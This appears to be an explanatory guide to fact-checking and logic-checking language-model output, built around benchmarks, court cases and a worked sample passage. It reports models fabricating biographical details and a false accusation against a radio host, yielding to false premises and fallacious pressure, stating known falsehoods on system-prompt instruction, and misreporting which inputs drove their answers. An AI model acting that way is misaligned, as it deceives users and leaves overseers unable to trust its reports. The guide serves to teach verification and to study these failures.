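| gpt-oss-120b | August | 30% | 49% |
| gpt-oss-20b | August | 16% | 53% |

The newer o3 answered more questions correctly than o1 but also made up twice as many answers. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall. If both columns are shares of all questions, o1 left 37% unanswered and o3 left 8%.

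The two hallucination rates for o4-mini differ by 12 percentage points even though its accuracy stayed the same, so the rate seems to depend a good deal on how OpenAI ran or graded the test. All these models are now old, and the figures are mainly useful as a record of how badly models could do on facts about people without looking them up.

### One researcher's life in 33 biographies

*MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) tests what models say about its author, Martin Monperrus, a computer scientist who is not widely known. A test about famous people doesn't show how models describe everyone else. Monperrus has no known namesakes, so a false statement about him is unlikely to be true of another Martin Monperrus. He sent each model the request "biography of Martin Monperrus" and marked the false statements himself.

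| Detail | Truth | What some models generated |
|---|---|---|
| Year of birth | 1981 | 1978 |
| Year of doctorate | 2008 | 2007, 2009 |
| University of doctorate | Rennes 1 | Lille, Bordeaux |
| Subject of doctorate | Model-driven software engineering | Genetic algorithms, debugging, program analysis |
| Postdoctoral position | TU Darmstadt | McGill, Gothenburg, Rennes |
| Awards | Neither of these | ACM Distinguished Scientist, a European Research Council award |

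Most of these errors are close to the truth. The wrong dates for his doctorate are off by one year, and the wrong universities are French, like the real one. He does have a connection to Rennes, but one model placed it too late in his life. Models also credited him with tools he did not write, including one that his former students built without him. Five models made up names for his research group, each with a suitable acronym, such as SOFT or SWIT.

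Three models gave the same wrong year for his doctorate, 2007, and three wrongly credited him with the European Research Council award. Asking a second or third chatbot therefore does not provide an independent check.

The full ranking lists 33 models, although the abstract mentions 29. Thirteen of the 33 made no errors, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Another 13 made one to five errors, and the remaining seven made at least seven each. Newer models sometimes made more errors than older ones. For example, Gemini 3 Pro made four, while the earlier Gemini 2.0 Flash made none.

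These error counts are not adjusted for length, so they favour models that write little. The longest biography, by gpt-oss-20b, had at least 10 errors. It was eight times as long as the shortest, by GPT-5 nano, which had none. Qwen3-235B avoided errors by answering that there was no widely recognised figure with that name. Monperrus accepts this answer as correct, but it does not help someone who wants a biography. The test consists of one question about one person, so a model's ranking may partly be luck.

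#### Automating the check

Monperrus also tested whether a model could do the marking. Each of five judge models received a biography and a list of all the false statements he had found across the models, and had to pick out the ones that the biography contained. The score combines precision P (the share of the judge's picks that were right) with recall R (the share of the errors that it found):

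F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Gemini 3 Pro did best. With a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.88, its F1 was 0.93. GPT-4o mini scored only 0.29.

The best score is less encouraging than it looks, because the judge had the list of errors. It could not catch a new fabrication, which would not be on the list. A person checking an unfamiliar biography has no such list and has to check the records.

### Checking a concept

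For a concept, the checker has to confirm that the term exists, means what the text says and has the stated origin.

A reader can check whether a technical term exists by searching for it in quotation marks together with the name of the field. A textbook, specialist dictionary or review that defines the term is better evidence than a page that merely uses it, which may have copied it from another source. The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" occurs in about two dozen scientific papers, but there is no such technique. The phrase may have arisen when software scanned a 1959 article and joined words from two neighbouring columns.

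A reader can check a text's definition of a concept by comparing it with the standard one and looking for a case that fits only one of them. For example, a model's output may define a "significant" effect in a drug trial as a large one. In statistics, the word means that the result would be unlikely if the drug had no effect, so a tiny benefit in a huge trial can fit the standard definition but not the model's.

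A fact-checker can trace a term's origin by finding its earliest dated use and following any credit given there back to the person who coined it. Darwin, for example, credited "survival of the fittest" to Herbert Spencer.

#### Terms that explain themselves

A model can define a term that occurs nowhere in its training text, because the parts of the term suggest a meaning. In April 2025 people noticed that Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, were explaining sayings that users had made up. One summary explained "you can't lick a badger twice" as meaning that you can't trick someone a second time.

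The explanation is plausible, since the saying could easily mean that. This is why a sensible definition is not evidence that a term exists.

In the sample passage, the user's question supplied the term "tidal consent". A model could have guessed the definition "agreement that fades" from the two words alone, even if the supervisor had made the term up. Brankmoor's 2014 book confirms that the term exists and has this meaning.

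Checking a term against a dictionary is less reliable for new terms and for terms used only within one company or laboratory, because dictionaries may not include them. A checker who finds nothing should write "no standard definition found" and ask the user where the term came from. A word can also have different meanings in neighbouring fields, so a definition from the wrong field may make a correct sentence look false.

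### When the question supplies the invention

When a user asks a question with a false premise, often by accident, the model adds detail to the user's error. Suppose the user in the sample believes sentence 4 and next asks, "Why did Brankmoor leave the law?" Any answer that gives a reason adds a second false claim.

In The Conversation's *You can persuade AI models to accept falsehoods as truth, study shows* (2026), Ashiqur KhudaBukhsh, who studies the social effects of AI, describes asking ChatGPT about the film *Good Will Hunting*. ChatGPT first picked a scene between leading characters as its favourite. KhudaBukhsh then asked about the scene with the Hitler reference. The film has no such scene, but ChatGPT gave a vivid and plausible description of one.

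His explanation is that films refer to Hitler often enough for the premise to look likely. One conversation isn't enough to establish this, but if he is right, false premises are most dangerous when they sound ordinary, and a model would be more likely to correct a question about a scene with a talking submarine.

KhudaBukhsh's research group later asked five leading models to describe nonexistent scenes from films and novels. The replies could include falsehoods, and a model might repeat them even after the researchers challenged them with facts. Checking the film or book settles whether a claim about it is true. Asking "Are you sure?" is a poor check, because a model may repeat a false statement or withdraw a true one because the user seems to doubt it.

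A more neutral question lowers the risk that the model will invent something to fit the question. "Does the film mention Hitler?" allows the answer no, whereas "What about the scene with the Hitler reference?" assumes the scene exists. When checking someone else's model output, it helps to ask for the question too, because the answer alone doesn't show whether an invention came from the question.

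#### What Anthropic has measured

A false-premise test measures how often a model points out a false assumption instead of building on it. Anthropic's *System Cards* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) both include such a test. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7, released between the two, pushed back on false premises 77.2% of the time.

Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, has no separate false-premise test. In simulated conversations, Mythos 5.1 misreported the contents of files and earlier messages much less than previous models and was less inclined to flatter or agree with the user. Both results are encouraging, but neither measures how often the model accepts a false premise.

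The September card includes a related test called MASK. Testers first get the model to state its belief on a question, then pressure it to state the opposite. The score is the share of 904 prompts on which the model does not contradict that belief. Mythos 5.1 scored lower than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview.

Anthropic traces the drop to system prompts, the instructions a developer gives the model before the user's first message. If a system prompt included instructions to do so, Mythos 5.1 would write that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. In its reasoning, it identified the claims as false but classed the request as "low-harm".

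This differs from the film example, where ChatGPT may have had no information that ruled the scene out, but the reader gets a false claim in both cases. A false claim can come from instructions that the reader never sees, so an answer from a chatbot on somebody's website needs the same check as any other, however good the underlying model is.

### False accusations in court

When a model makes up an accusation against someone, that person may sue the developer. Courts have so far reached different results because the cases vary in their facts and in the law that applies.

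#### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl gave ChatGPT the web address of a lawsuit and asked for a summary. ChatGPT replied that it could not open links. When he tried again, it generated a summary that falsely accused Mark Walters, a radio host with no part in the lawsuit, of financial wrongdoing. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

In May 2025 the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for OpenAI without a trial. It gave several grounds, each of which was enough to defeat the claim:

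- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had warned him about its limits, and he established within about an hour and a half that the accusation was untrue.
- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. He could not prove negligence. As a public figure he also had to prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.
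- Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual loss, and the court found no basis for other damages.

The first ground depends heavily on what Riehl did. He doubted the summary, checked it and did not publish it. A court might rule differently if a reader who had not been warned had believed the accusation and acted on it.

#### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google over false statements about him by its AI tools. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Google lost its attempt to end the case early. The decision requires Google to defend the suit but does not establish that Google defamed him. Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over its AI, but they settled in August 2025, so no court decided that dispute.

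Actual malice is an obstacle here too. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, discusses Starbuck's unusual theory for proving it, and the article's title refers to a chatbot that "Allegedly Rats Out Its Maker". If the theory relies on what the chatbot wrote about Google, it is weak, because a model's statement about its developer's intentions is another unsourced claim that needs confirmation from something like internal documents or testimony.

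#### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for false claims in AI Overviews, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (2026). Google is challenging the decision, so it may be overturned.

The dispute is about whether an AI summary is the platform's own statement. Online platforms usually argue that they only display what other people have written, and that warnings about possible mistakes should protect them. Irish Sun's *German court holds Google responsible for AI search errors*, a republished report by the Russian state broadcaster RT, describes the Munich regional court's ruling as a challenge to the idea that AI answers merely compile third-party content. On this reading of the ruling, Google is directly responsible for the answer, even if it draws on other websites.

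The reasoning fits how these systems work. A search result shows a published sentence, whereas a model generates a new one that may not appear on any of the pages it draws on. If it doesn't, no other author can be held responsible for it.

Someone who finds a false accusation about themselves in a model's answer should save the complete exchange at once, with the date and the name of the product. The same question may produce a different answer the next day, and without a saved copy the person may be unable to show what the first one contained.

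## Checking that the conclusion follows from the reasons

A conclusion can fail to follow from the reasons given for it even when the sources are real, the quotations are accurate and every fact is correct. To find this kind of error, the checker assumes that the premises are true and checks only whether they support the conclusion.

### The check in four steps

1. Write out the premises and the conclusion as separate sentences, in plain words. Leave out emotional language, because *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025) found that emotional framing by AI makes people worse at detecting fallacies. Words such as "so" and "because" show where the writer claims a logical link, but not that the link exists. Lei and Huang, in *Boosting Logical Fallacy Reasoning in LLMs via Logical Structure Tree*, observed that fallacies often use such words to signal a link that the content does not support.

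2. Add the unstated premise. "He is a pilot, so he has good eyesight" depends on the premise that pilots have good eyesight. Choose a premise that the writer would probably accept, then check whether it is true. Any argument becomes valid if the checker adds "if these reasons are true, so is the conclusion", so an added premise helps only if there is some reason to believe it.

3. If the writer presents the argument as conclusive, look for a counterexample, which is a possible situation where all the premises are true and the conclusion is false. One counterexample shows that the argument is invalid. Failing to find one proves less, because the checker may simply not have thought of it.

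4. If the writer claims only that the conclusion is likely, ask how much the reasons raise its probability. To answer this, the checker has to consider how likely the same evidence would be if the conclusion were false.

Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability, makes the fourth step exact. If C is the conclusion and E is the evidence in the premises, then

P(C | E) / P(not C | E) = P(C) / P(not C) × P(E | C) / P(E | not C)

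The left side is the odds of C after seeing the evidence, and the first fraction on the right is the odds before seeing it. The last fraction is how many times more likely the evidence is if C is true than if C is false. If it equals 1, the evidence doesn't support C, however well it seems to fit. A checker seldom has exact numbers, but rough ones are often enough to show that a conclusion is too confident.

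### Sentence 5 of the sample passage

The fifth sentence of the sample is "If workers no longer agree with a rule, they stop following it, and your figures show that workers at Halvern have stopped wearing helmets, so they no longer agree with the helmet rule." Written out, the argument is:

- Premise: if workers no longer agree with a rule, they stop following it.
- Premise: workers at Halvern have stopped wearing helmets.
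- Conclusion: workers at Halvern no longer agree with the helmet rule.

The argument has the form "if P then Q; Q; so P", which is affirming the consequent. For a counterexample, suppose everyone at the port agrees with the rule but the port has run out of helmets. Both premises are still true but the conclusion is false, so the argument is invalid.

The checker could make the argument valid by adding the unstated premise that workers stop following a rule only if they no longer agree with it. But that premise is hard to believe, since shortages, hot weather and a change of manager can all stop people wearing helmets.

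An example of another repair comes from Hong and colleagues, who had experts correct fallacious arguments with as few changes as possible. One result was "if it is sunny, I'll go hiking; it is sunny; so I'll go hiking". The same repair at Halvern would start from the premise that workers no longer agree with the rule and conclude that they will stop wearing helmets. This argument is valid, but it needs separate evidence of what the workers think, such as a survey.

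A charitable reader might take the sentence as a claim about what is likely. Suppose there was a 20% chance of faded agreement before anyone saw the figures, and that the chance of workers no longer wearing helmets was 90% if agreement had faded and 30% if it had not. The odds of faded agreement then rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of about 43%. The figures make faded agreement about twice as likely as before, but still less likely than not.

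The checker records a formal fallacy. A corrected sentence would be "Workers at Halvern may no longer agree with the helmet rule, but a shortage of helmets would also explain your figures."

### Eight fallacies to look for

All the examples in this table are made up.

| Fallacy | What goes wrong | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirming the consequent | The argument treats one possible explanation as the only one | If the server is down, the page won't load. The page won't load, so the server is down | What else could make the second premise true? |
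| Hasty generalization | A few cases stand in for a whole group | Both bakeries I tried in the city close on Mondays, so the city's bakeries close on Mondays | How many cases are there, and how did the writer pick them? |
| False cause | One thing follows or accompanies another, and the writer infers that it was the cause | Sales rose after we changed the logo, so the new logo raised sales | Would the same thing have happened anyway? |
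| False dilemma | The argument leaves out options | We can't ban cars from the centre, so we must accept dirty air | Is there a third option, or could both be true? |
| Circular reasoning | A premise repeats the conclusion | The report is reliable because everything in it can be trusted | Would somebody who doubts the conclusion accept the premise? |
| Equivocation | A word changes its meaning partway through | The drug had a significant effect, and significant effects matter to patients, so this one will matter to patients | Does the argument still work with the word's definition in each place? |
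| Unsound appeal to authority | The authority gives little reason to believe the claim | A prizewinning physicist recommends this diet, so it works | Is this the person's field, and do other experts agree? |
| False balance | The argument treats unequal sides as equal | Forty inspectors call the bridge unsafe and one calls it safe, so the question is still open | How much evidence does each side have? |

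Sound arguments can look like some of these fallacies. A chemist who measures the melting point of one pure sample can generalize to other pure samples of the same substance because they vary very little. "The number is not even, so it is odd" is valid for whole numbers because every whole number is one or the other. False balance, by contrast, is easy to miss because every sentence in a falsely balanced answer may be true.

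### Writing, recognizing and resisting fallacies

A model may avoid fallacies in its own arguments, recognize them in a text, or keep a correct answer when someone uses one to argue against it. These are different abilities, and most studies measure only one. A high score for recognizing fallacies, for example, doesn't show that the model's own arguments are sound.

#### Writing arguments without fallacies

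*A Logical Fallacy-Informed Framework for Argument Generation* (Mouchel, Paul and colleagues, 2024) counted fallacies in arguments by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and small versions of Mistral and Llama-2. Each model argued an assigned side on 100 topics, and GPT-4 judged whether the arguments contained any of 13 types of fallacy.

| Type | ChatGPT | Mistral | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty generalization | 9% | 10% | 13% |
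| Circular reasoning | 3% | 21% | 29% |
| False cause | 4% | 4% | 3% |
| False dilemma | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| "Fallacy of logic" | 2% | 0% | 6% |
| Appeal to emotion or irrelevance | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| Any type | 21% | 38% | 55% |

The researchers also tried a longer request that defined fallacies, gave two examples and told the model to avoid them. The totals fell to 14% for ChatGPT, 18% for Mistral and 21% for Llama-2. When they instead gave Llama-2 passages from Wikipedia, its total fell from 55% to 37%, mainly because it produced fewer circular arguments.

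They then trained the two smaller models to avoid fallacies. ChatGPT produced 7,872 fallacious arguments, which they paired with sound ones on the same topics. Training tries to lower a number called the loss, which here had two parts:

loss = preference loss + λ × classification loss

The preference loss falls when the model favours the sound argument in a pair over the fallacious one. The classification loss falls when the model identifies the type of fallacy, and common types count for more. The researchers set λ, the weight of the classification loss, to 0.3.

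On 400 test arguments, Llama-2's fallacy rate was 34.5% after ordinary training on sound arguments and 17% after the new training. All of the improvement came from hasty generalization, which fell from 27.5% to 7%, while the other types together rose from 7% to 10%. When the researchers gave all types of fallacy equal weight in the classification loss, the overall rate was 29%. The new training also lowered the rate on 100 topics from another collection, but by less, from 58% to 45%.

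These figures come from old models and from arguments of about 5 to 20 words. An argument that short has little room for reasons, which may be why so many were circular or generalized too far. The researchers also took their mix of fallacies from a collection called LOGIC, and *Beyond Logical Forms* (2026) points out that LOGIC's simple sentences do not cover the full range. The study is therefore better evidence that models write fallacies than of how often current models do so in long answers.

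Of the eight fallacies listed earlier, the study measured hasty generalization, false cause, false dilemma, circular reasoning and equivocation. Equivocation was absent from the first test and made up about 1% of arguments after ordinary training. People commonly report the other three, affirming the consequent, false balance and unsound appeals to authority, in model text. The study gives no separate rate for affirming the consequent, because the nearest category is the broad "fallacy of logic", and it had no category for false balance. It found no unsound appeals to authority, since GPT-4 never chose the nearest category.

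#### Recognizing fallacies

SmartyPat-Bench tests whether models can detect a fallacy and name its type. For *Socrates or Smartypants* (a 2026 conference paper), Xu, Ding and colleagues collected 502 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask deliberately bad science questions, such as why meteors always land in craters. They labelled the posts using 14 types of fallacy and added 502 sound sentences from ordinary web text.

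Nine models had F1 scores (precision and recall combined) between about 0.85 and 0.93 for telling fallacious sentences from sound ones. They missed almost no fallacies, so nearly all their errors were false alarms. Claude 3.7, for example, flagged the advice that a beginner should start with a flat board. A model that found all 502 fallacies and had an F1 of 0.85 would also have flagged about 177 sound sentences, or 35% of them. At 0.93, it would have flagged about 15%.

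Models that reason before answering tended to raise more false alarms but were generally better at naming the type of fallacy. The researchers gave a model 1/i points for a right label in position i of its list and subtracted 1/i for a wrong one. Even the best model, o3-mini, scored −8.41, and Llama 3.1 scored lowest, at −304.63.

The posts are jokes, so they differ a good deal from the arguments in a model's report. 35% of the labels mark false premises rather than faulty inferences, and only 11 posts are labeled as false cause.

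*Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Singh, 2026) found the same tendency to raise false alarms on more ordinary arguments. The test used 150 valid and 150 fallacious arguments, mostly from Reddit. Many of the valid ones contained phrases, such as "experts say", that also appear in fallacies. When asked "Does this argument have a logical fallacy?", Llama-3.3-70B called 74% of the valid arguments fallacious. When told to classify each argument as valid or fallacious, with a brief explanation of each option, it called 18.7% of them fallacious.

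The difference greatly affects how useful a model is for screening a text. Suppose 20 of 100 arguments are fallacious and the model flags all 20. At the higher error rate, it would also flag 59 of the 80 valid arguments, so a quarter of its flags would be right. At the lower rate, it would flag 15 valid ones, and 57% of its flags would be right. A checker should offer the model "valid" as an equal option and treat each flag as a reason to go through the four steps.

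Older results show that naming a fallacy is much harder than noticing one. In 2023, Hong and colleagues tested models on 4,640 single-step arguments, ten fallacious and ten correct for each of 232 types of fallacy. GPT-4 judged 87.7% of the arguments correctly, but picked the right name for only 35.0% of the fallacious ones. Giving GPT-4 the definition of the relevant fallacy raised its accuracy at noticing errors by only 0.3 percentage points, and doing the same for most other models lowered theirs.

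A model is also more likely to misjudge at least one step in a longer argument. If it judges each step correctly 87.7% of the time and its errors are independent, it has only a 52% chance (0.877⁵) of judging every step of a five-step argument correctly.

Jeong, Jang and Park (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Better Logical Fallacy Reasoners*, found that giving a model questions about an argument helps it identify fallacies more than giving it definitions. Without these questions, GPT-4 named the type of fallacy correctly for 18% to 60% of the arguments, depending on which of five collections they came from. Accuracy rose in all five, to between 40% and 86%, when GPT-4 received questions that another model had written from the argument's goal, an explanation of its reasoning and a possible counterargument. Questions based on the explanation helped most, which suggests asking a model to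 lay out the reasoning before it gives a verdict.

#### Resisting fallacious arguments

LoFa, a benchmark from June 2026, measures whether a fallacious argument can talk a model out of a right answer. Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry?*, built it from 1,952 questions with a single right answer and 19,492 fallacious arguments of ten types. Each trial goes as follows:

1. The model answers a question, such as which element is the most abundant in the Earth's crust. The trial continues only if the answer is right (oxygen).
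2. The researchers state a false answer (silicon) without any argument. If the model accepts it, the trial ends.
3. They present up to three fallacious arguments for the false answer and repeat the question after each one.

The score leaves out questions that the model could not answer and those where the bare claim was enough to change its mind:

resistance = trials without a wrong answer after three arguments / trials that reached the third step

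The table gives this score for two of the six models and seven of the ten fallacies.

| Fallacy | Llama-3.1-405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Equivocation | 29.4% | 86.8% |
| Straw man | 57.1% | 85.5% |
| False dilemma | 73.9% | 90.9% |
| Appeal to authority | 80.1% | 80.2% |
| Hasty generalization | 85.2% | 94.1% |
| False cause | 86.0% | 92.6% |
| Circular reasoning | 93.0% | 92.6% |
| Average of all ten | 77.2% | 89.5% |

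Shen and colleagues conclude that models are most vulnerable to fallacies that distract or distort. For Llama, the evidence for this comes mainly from equivocation and the straw man, because it resisted red herrings (irrelevant distractions) 89% of the time. GPT-4 had a different weak point, appeals to authority. It resisted them only 39.2% of the time on one of the four sets of questions, though more than 70% of the time on the others. Asking it to reason step by step on that set raised its resistance to most fallacies by 7 to 13 percentage points but lowered its resistance to appeals to authority by about 2 points.

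LoFa doesn't fully separate bad reasoning from false information. To make the arguments persuasive, the researchers had one model invent supporting "facts" and another work them in. A model may therefore have changed its answer because of an invented fact rather than the fallacy. Testing the same invented facts in an argument with sound reasoning would help separate the two causes. The scores also don't cover newer commercial models, because the researchers queried the commercial models between May and July 2025.

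In an earlier benchmark, LOGICOM, one model tried to persuade another to change its mind on controversial topics. *How Susceptible Are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?* (Payandeh, Pluth and colleagues, 2024) reported that fallacious arguments wrongly convinced models more often than logical ones did, by 41% for GPT-3.5 and 69% for GPT-4. Shen and colleagues object that many of these topics, such as whether the school day should be longer, have no right answer. A model that changes its mind about them has not necessarily made a mistake.

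Arguments can change a model's answer without being false or fallacious. In *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, Cisneros-Velarde (2026) gave five models true but one-sided arguments on 30 disputed historical, political and religious questions. One model, gpt-oss-120b, answered "I agree" to one of the 30 viewpoints when given no arguments, and to 12 when given a paragraph of arguments in favour. Arguments about a different question had less effect, so the content mattered and not just the pressure to agree. Someone checking a model's conclusion should therefore check whether the request gave only one side's reasons.

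### Why careful readers disagree about fallacies

Counts of fallacies depend on labels, and people often disagree about them. Mouchel and colleagues asked crowd workers to sort 200 arguments into 13 types of fallacy or "not a fallacy". Three workers labelled each argument, and at least two of the three chose the same label for only 47% of them.

The researchers then changed the task and asked workers only whether they agreed with GPT-4's label. This time the majority agreed with GPT-4 95.5% of the time. To measure how well the workers agreed with one another, the researchers used a statistic called kappa, which corrects for chance:

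κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With two possible answers, chance agreement is 0.5, so the kappa of 0.64 means that two workers gave the same answer 82% of the time. The second task is easier, but it can hide disagreement, because a worker may accept a reasonable label that they would not have thought of themselves. The 95.5% therefore shows that GPT-4's labels are defensible, but other labels may also be right.

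Labellers disagree partly because a passage can fit several labels. "My neighbour took the tablets and her cold went away, so they cure colds" generalizes from one person and also assumes that the tablets worked because her cold went away after she took them. Mouchel and colleagues labelled 200 arguments themselves, and GPT-4 often chose hasty generalization where they had chosen false cause. SmartyPat-Bench has 621 labels for its 502 posts, and Xu and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed classification of fallacies.

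People also differ in how charitably they read. Singh's two annotators disagreed about "Sally doesn't believe in God, so she must be an atheist". One saw a false dilemma because the argument leaves out agnostics, while the other took "atheist" to mean anyone who doesn't believe in God, which makes the argument valid. They also disagreed about "Think of the poor families being torn apart!", which could be meant to replace reasons with pity or could point to a harm that a fair decision should consider.

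Judgements about fallacies are partly subjective, and researchers can allow for this when they score models. *MAFALDA* (Helwe, Calamai and colleagues, 2023) merges several earlier collections of fallacies and uses labels and scoring designed for this subjectivity.

For someone checking a text, the gap in the argument matters more than the name of the fallacy. The writer can see what to fix from a comment like "The figures don't rule out a shortage of helmets", but not from the label "informal fallacy". If the argument works on a charitable reading, the checker can ask the writer to state the missing premise or definition. If the writer accepts that addition and it is true, there is no fallacy to record.

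### What a proof checker can guarantee

In mathematics, a computer can check every step of an argument, even when the proof is too long for a person to check line by line. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that mathematicians rewrite a proof as code, which a program such as Lean can then verify. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports that by September 2026 Anthropic had announced a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean code.

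Lean's kernel, a small core program, checks proofs without trusting whoever or whatever produced them (Subramanian, *Lean*, 2026). In Lean, a proof of "if P then Q" works like a function that turns a proof of P into a proof of Q. The function doesn't accept a proof of Q as input, so Lean rejects affirming the consequent.

Lean also blocks several other fallacies on the list. A proof cannot rely on an unstated premise, because every step has to follow from definitions, accepted axioms, stated assumptions or earlier results. Each term keeps its formal definition, which prevents equivocation. A proof also cannot use the theorem to justify itself.

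Formal verification can settle doubts even among experts. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) recounts that Thomas Hales wanted to convince the world that his proof of the Kepler conjecture was correct, while Peter Scholze wanted to convince himself about one of his results. Slides from Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, report that a team verified Scholze's proof with only minor corrections, without fully understanding it.

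The same property makes Lean useful for proofs that AI produces. A model can try many times, and Lean will reject every attempt that contains an invalid step. In January 2026, according to Lean FRO's timeline, people working with AI produced proofs, with Lean versions, of previously open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The timeline also records that the AxiomProver system solved 8 of the 12 problems in the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition. A chatbot's prose usually reaches the reader without such a check, so these results are consistent with the fallacy rates above.

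One limit of the guarantee is that Lean is itself software and can contain errors. Trail of Bits found a bug in all stable versions up to 4.33.1 that let a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem pass. Lean's developers have since fixed it, and the bug is not evidence of an error in Anthropic's proof. Running a proof through a second, independently written checker reduces this risk.

Lean also cannot check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. If somebody translates a theorem incorrectly, Lean may verify a proof of something else. A person still has to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the original claim.

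Most arguments in everyday prose also have premises about the world, and many aim only to make a conclusion likely. Lean can check a calculation of probabilities, but not whether the numbers in it are realistic. If somebody translated sentence 5 into Lean, Lean would reject the step to the conclusion that the workers no longer agreed with the rule. If they added the premise that workers stop following a rule only when they no longer agree with it, Lean would accept the argument, even if the workers had stopped because the port ran out of helmets.

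## Checking a model's account of how it reached its answer

The reasons in a text may support its conclusion without being what led the model to it. If an answer ends with "I concluded this because of your figures", that sentence attributes the answer to the figures, and this causal claim can be false. The model generates the sentence token by token like the rest of the answer, and nothing in that process ensures that it matches what the answer really depended on.

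Researchers can check a model's account of how it reached its answer by experiment, but not by searching a library or archive. They can easily ask the model the same question again with one remark removed from the conversation. People misreport their own reasons too, but this test isn't possible with them because nobody can erase a remark from a person's memory.

### The removal test

1. List what the request contained besides the question, such as a user's opinion, a document or a search result. Pick one piece that points to the answer the model gave, whether or not the model's account mentions it.

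2. Delete that piece and change nothing else. Send the shortened request four times, each time in a new conversation and with any memory of past chats turned off. Otherwise the model may still have the deleted piece.

3. Count how many of the four answers match the original one. If none or one does, the original answer depended on the piece. If three or four do, it didn't. Two matches leave the question open, so send more repeats.

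4. Compare the result with the model's account.

One repeat is not enough, because models choose tokens partly at random. Suppose a model would give the same answer 90% of the time without the piece. A single repeat would still have a 10% chance of giving a different answer, which would make the original answer look dependent on the piece. With four repeats, the chance that at most one gives the original answer is only 0.4%. If the model would give that answer half the time, the chance rises to 31%, so close cases need more than four repeats.

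### Sentence 6 of the sample passage

The sixth sentence of the sample is "I based this conclusion on your figures alone, not on your supervisor's view." The conclusion is that the workers no longer agree with the helmet rule. The supervisor's remark about tidal consent supports the same conclusion, so it is the remark to remove to test this claim.

The checker deletes the remark, keeps the question and the figures, and sends the request four times. All four answers give a shortage of helmets as the cause. The checker also resends the full request, in case the first answer was a fluke, and the answer again gives fading agreement as the cause. The conclusion therefore depended on the remark, and sentence 6 is false.

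The figures may also have mattered, and the checker could test that by deleting them instead. The result also doesn't show how the remark affected the answer. The remark contained both an opinion and the term "tidal consent", so the model may have followed the supervisor or just picked up a theory it would not otherwise have used. Keeping the term but removing the supervisor's opinion would help show which happened.

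A user who believed sentence 6 would think the supervisor and the model had reached the same view independently. A corrected version would be: "This conclusion depends on your supervisor's remark. Without it, I would have suggested a shortage of helmets."

### Why agreement does not show dependence

A user can see that an answer agrees with a suggestion, but not whether the model would have given the same answer anyway. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) gives real examples of answers that would have been the same without the suggestion and of answers that would have changed.

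One request asked how many houses there are in a game of Monopoly and suggested 32. The model answered 32, as it did in all four repeats without the suggestion. Another asked which character Patrick Duffy played in the television series *Dallas* and suggested J.R. Ewing. The model answered J.R. Ewing, but all four repeats without the suggestion gave the correct answer, Bobby Ewing. Both answers agreed with the user, but the *Dallas* answer depended on the suggestion, so only the Monopoly answer gives the user some reason to be more confident.

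The model's account was wrong both times, even though the researchers had already trained it to give better accounts. It credited the user for the Monopoly answer and said it would not have given that answer otherwise. It credited nobody for the *Dallas* answer.

#### The definition and the score

Zhou and colleagues turn the removal test into a definition. Let s be a piece of information that supports the answer a_s, and let a be the model's answer when s is present. The model then answers N = 4 times without s, and c is the number of those answers that match a_s. The piece s is

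- influential if a matches a_s and c ≤ 1,
- non-influential if a does not match a_s or c ≥ 3,
- unscored if a matches a_s and c = 2.

An account can go wrong in two ways. An omission leaves out an influential piece. A false attribution, in the researchers' narrow sense, credits a non-influential one. Their score gives both errors equal weight:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of influential pieces credited + share of non-influential pieces not credited)

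A model that always credits the user gets 100% on the first share and 0% on the second, so it scores 0.50. A model that never credits the user also scores 0.50, as does random guessing. Ordinary accuracy would favor the model that never credits the user, because most suggestions make no difference.

#### Results for eleven frontier models

In October 2026 the researchers tested eleven leading commercial models on 1,708 questions about trivia and common misconceptions. Each question came once with a correct suggestion and once with a wrong one, and the user always sounded unsure. The models had to end each response with a line naming any supplied information the answer depended on, or "none". The table shows six of the eleven models.

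| Model | Influential suggestions credited | Non-influential suggestions credited | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

All but two of the eleven models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5 mini, credited an influential suggestion in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of influential suggestions, but also 65% of those that made no difference, so a reader can infer very little about a suggestion's influence from whether GPT-5 mini credited it.

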